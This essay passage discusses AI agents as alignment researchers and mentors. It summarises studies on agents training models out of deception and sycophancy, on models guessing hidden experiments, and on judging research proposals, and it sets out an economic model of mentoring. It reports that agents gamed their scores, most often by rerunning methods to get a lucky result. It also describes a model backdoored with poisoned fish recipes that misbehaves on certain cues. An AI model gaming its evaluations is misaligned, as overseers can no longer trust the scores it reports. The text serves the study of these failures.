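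The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described in August 2026 did much better. Their task was to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days. For each test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

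$$\text{fraction closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, so a poor result on one test sharply lowers the overall score. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps on three tests would score about 17%, compared with 34% under an ordinary average.

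The agents improved all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

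Both teams used the same model, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the tasks. Chen's agents learned within the hour whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer. People had already made that judgement for Chen's agents by choosing the tests and checking examples from each by hand. The choice of tests mattered because when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The teams also set different standards, and it is easier to beat an untrained model than to satisfy a conference reviewer.

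When there is a good way to score results, a mentor's sense of which direction to pursue may add little. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the AI agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This finding applies only to problems where people already know how to measure success, and Chen and colleagues say it may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

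A student who copied these agents could also pick up bad habits. A monitor detected 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

### Can models predict what researchers would do?

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, describes an attempt to test judgement separately from the ability to carry out a project. Seven language models received four alignment papers with every experiment hidden except the main one, and had to guess the missing experiments, making up to 64 proposals at a time. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged which proposals matched the hidden experiments, so it might have favoured its own, although its scores were not unusually high. The table gives the results with 64 proposals.

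| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Average found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a description of its intended values | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Whether models notice words that someone else has put in their mouths | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| How a model's early training text affects its alignment | 9 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Bad behaviour that appears only with certain cues | 7 | 2 | 1.2 |

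In the last of these papers, researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish. The model behaved well in standard tests but badly when a question mentioned fish or the sea. All the models could guess obvious next steps, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. None guessed that the paper went on to study inoculation prompting. In this method, developers train a model on bad examples while instructing it to behave badly, hoping it will behave well without that instruction.

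The original researchers may have been thinking about inoculation prompting for other reasons, which a colleague down the corridor would have known, so this missing link isn't necessarily research taste. The models also got no credit for good experiments that weren't in the paper. One model proposed reversing the recipes so that only the fish dishes were safe, which sounds worth doing. A reader who was building a similar test pointed out that the authors' check for whether models had memorised the papers gave impossible answers. The authors agreed that the check was poor, but they and the reader both doubted that memorisation explained the results.

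In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI system, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result may be partly due to luck, although Fable 5 improved from 48% when it spent more effort on reasoning.

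The researchers also often disagreed with one another. Before Baig and colleagues filtered the judgements, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which reached 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. Recordings of the discussions showed that researchers often had different expectations about how a technique would work, or gave different weight to importance and feasibility. Some had misread the proposal. If a community shares research taste, as Collins's account suggests, its members should agree more often than this. However, all the proposals came from the same AI system and had already passed its filters, so many of them may have been similar in quality.

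Baig and colleagues also tried something close to Ricón's library by showing the models examples of researchers' judgements before the test. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%, but differences of this size could be due to chance. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student with a library of her mentor's decisions could easily make the same mistake.

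This test measures how well a model predicts researchers' preferences, not how projects turn out. A model that scored 77% would have learned what these researchers like, including any tendency to undervalue certain good ideas. For now, a beginner who asks a model which of two projects to pursue should give its answer little weight. She will get better help by asking it what could be wrong with each project, then asking someone experienced which of those problems are serious.

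### Paying for mentoring with work

AI systems could also make mentors harder to find. A new researcher often earns an expert's time by doing work the expert needs, and an AI agent can now do much of that work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) analyses this exchange with an economic model. Each person lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. A novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. She would pay to work for the best expert, but she has no savings, and she can't borrow because a lender could neither verify nor repossess what she learns. Her wage also can't fall below zero. She can therefore offer only her labour, which automation makes less valuable.

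In a made-up example, twelve novices are looking for work, and three experts have skill levels of 10, 8 and 3. At first each project needs six novices, so the two best experts hire all twelve. Then, because of automation, each project needs only four.

| Situation | Where the novices work | Average skill they acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 with the best expert, 6 with the second | 9 |
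| After automation | 4 with each of the three experts | 7 |
| After automation, if the best expert can run two projects | 8 with the best expert, 4 with the second | 9.3 |

In the second case, all twelve novices still have jobs, and output rises immediately because three projects run instead of two. But the next generation of experts is less skilled, and some of them will train the generation after that. Ide shows that growth can slow in this way even if entry-level employment doesn't fall. If automation instead saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more novices, as in the last row, growth speeds up. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of novices better, though nobody has yet tracked whom the displaced novices end up working for.

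The model assumes that every novice acquires all of her mentor's skill just by working for him. This assumption is far too strong, since more than half of the doctoral students Feldon and colleagues followed did not improve over four years. If many novices learn little from working for a good expert, losing the position harms them less than the model implies. The basic version also treats all routine tasks as equally good for learning, but a student may learn little about research from work that an AI agent could do.

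Even so, the exchange Ide describes is recognisable in alignment research. A fellow who writes code and runs experiments gives her mentor a reason to meet her every week, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did this kind of work without help. MATS already pays its fellows a stipend, so they can afford to learn. In Ide's model, the difficulty is that they have only their work to offer a mentor in return for teaching. A funder could pay the mentor directly to teach, which should help if he would otherwise give the fellow's work to an agent, but not if he has no spare time.
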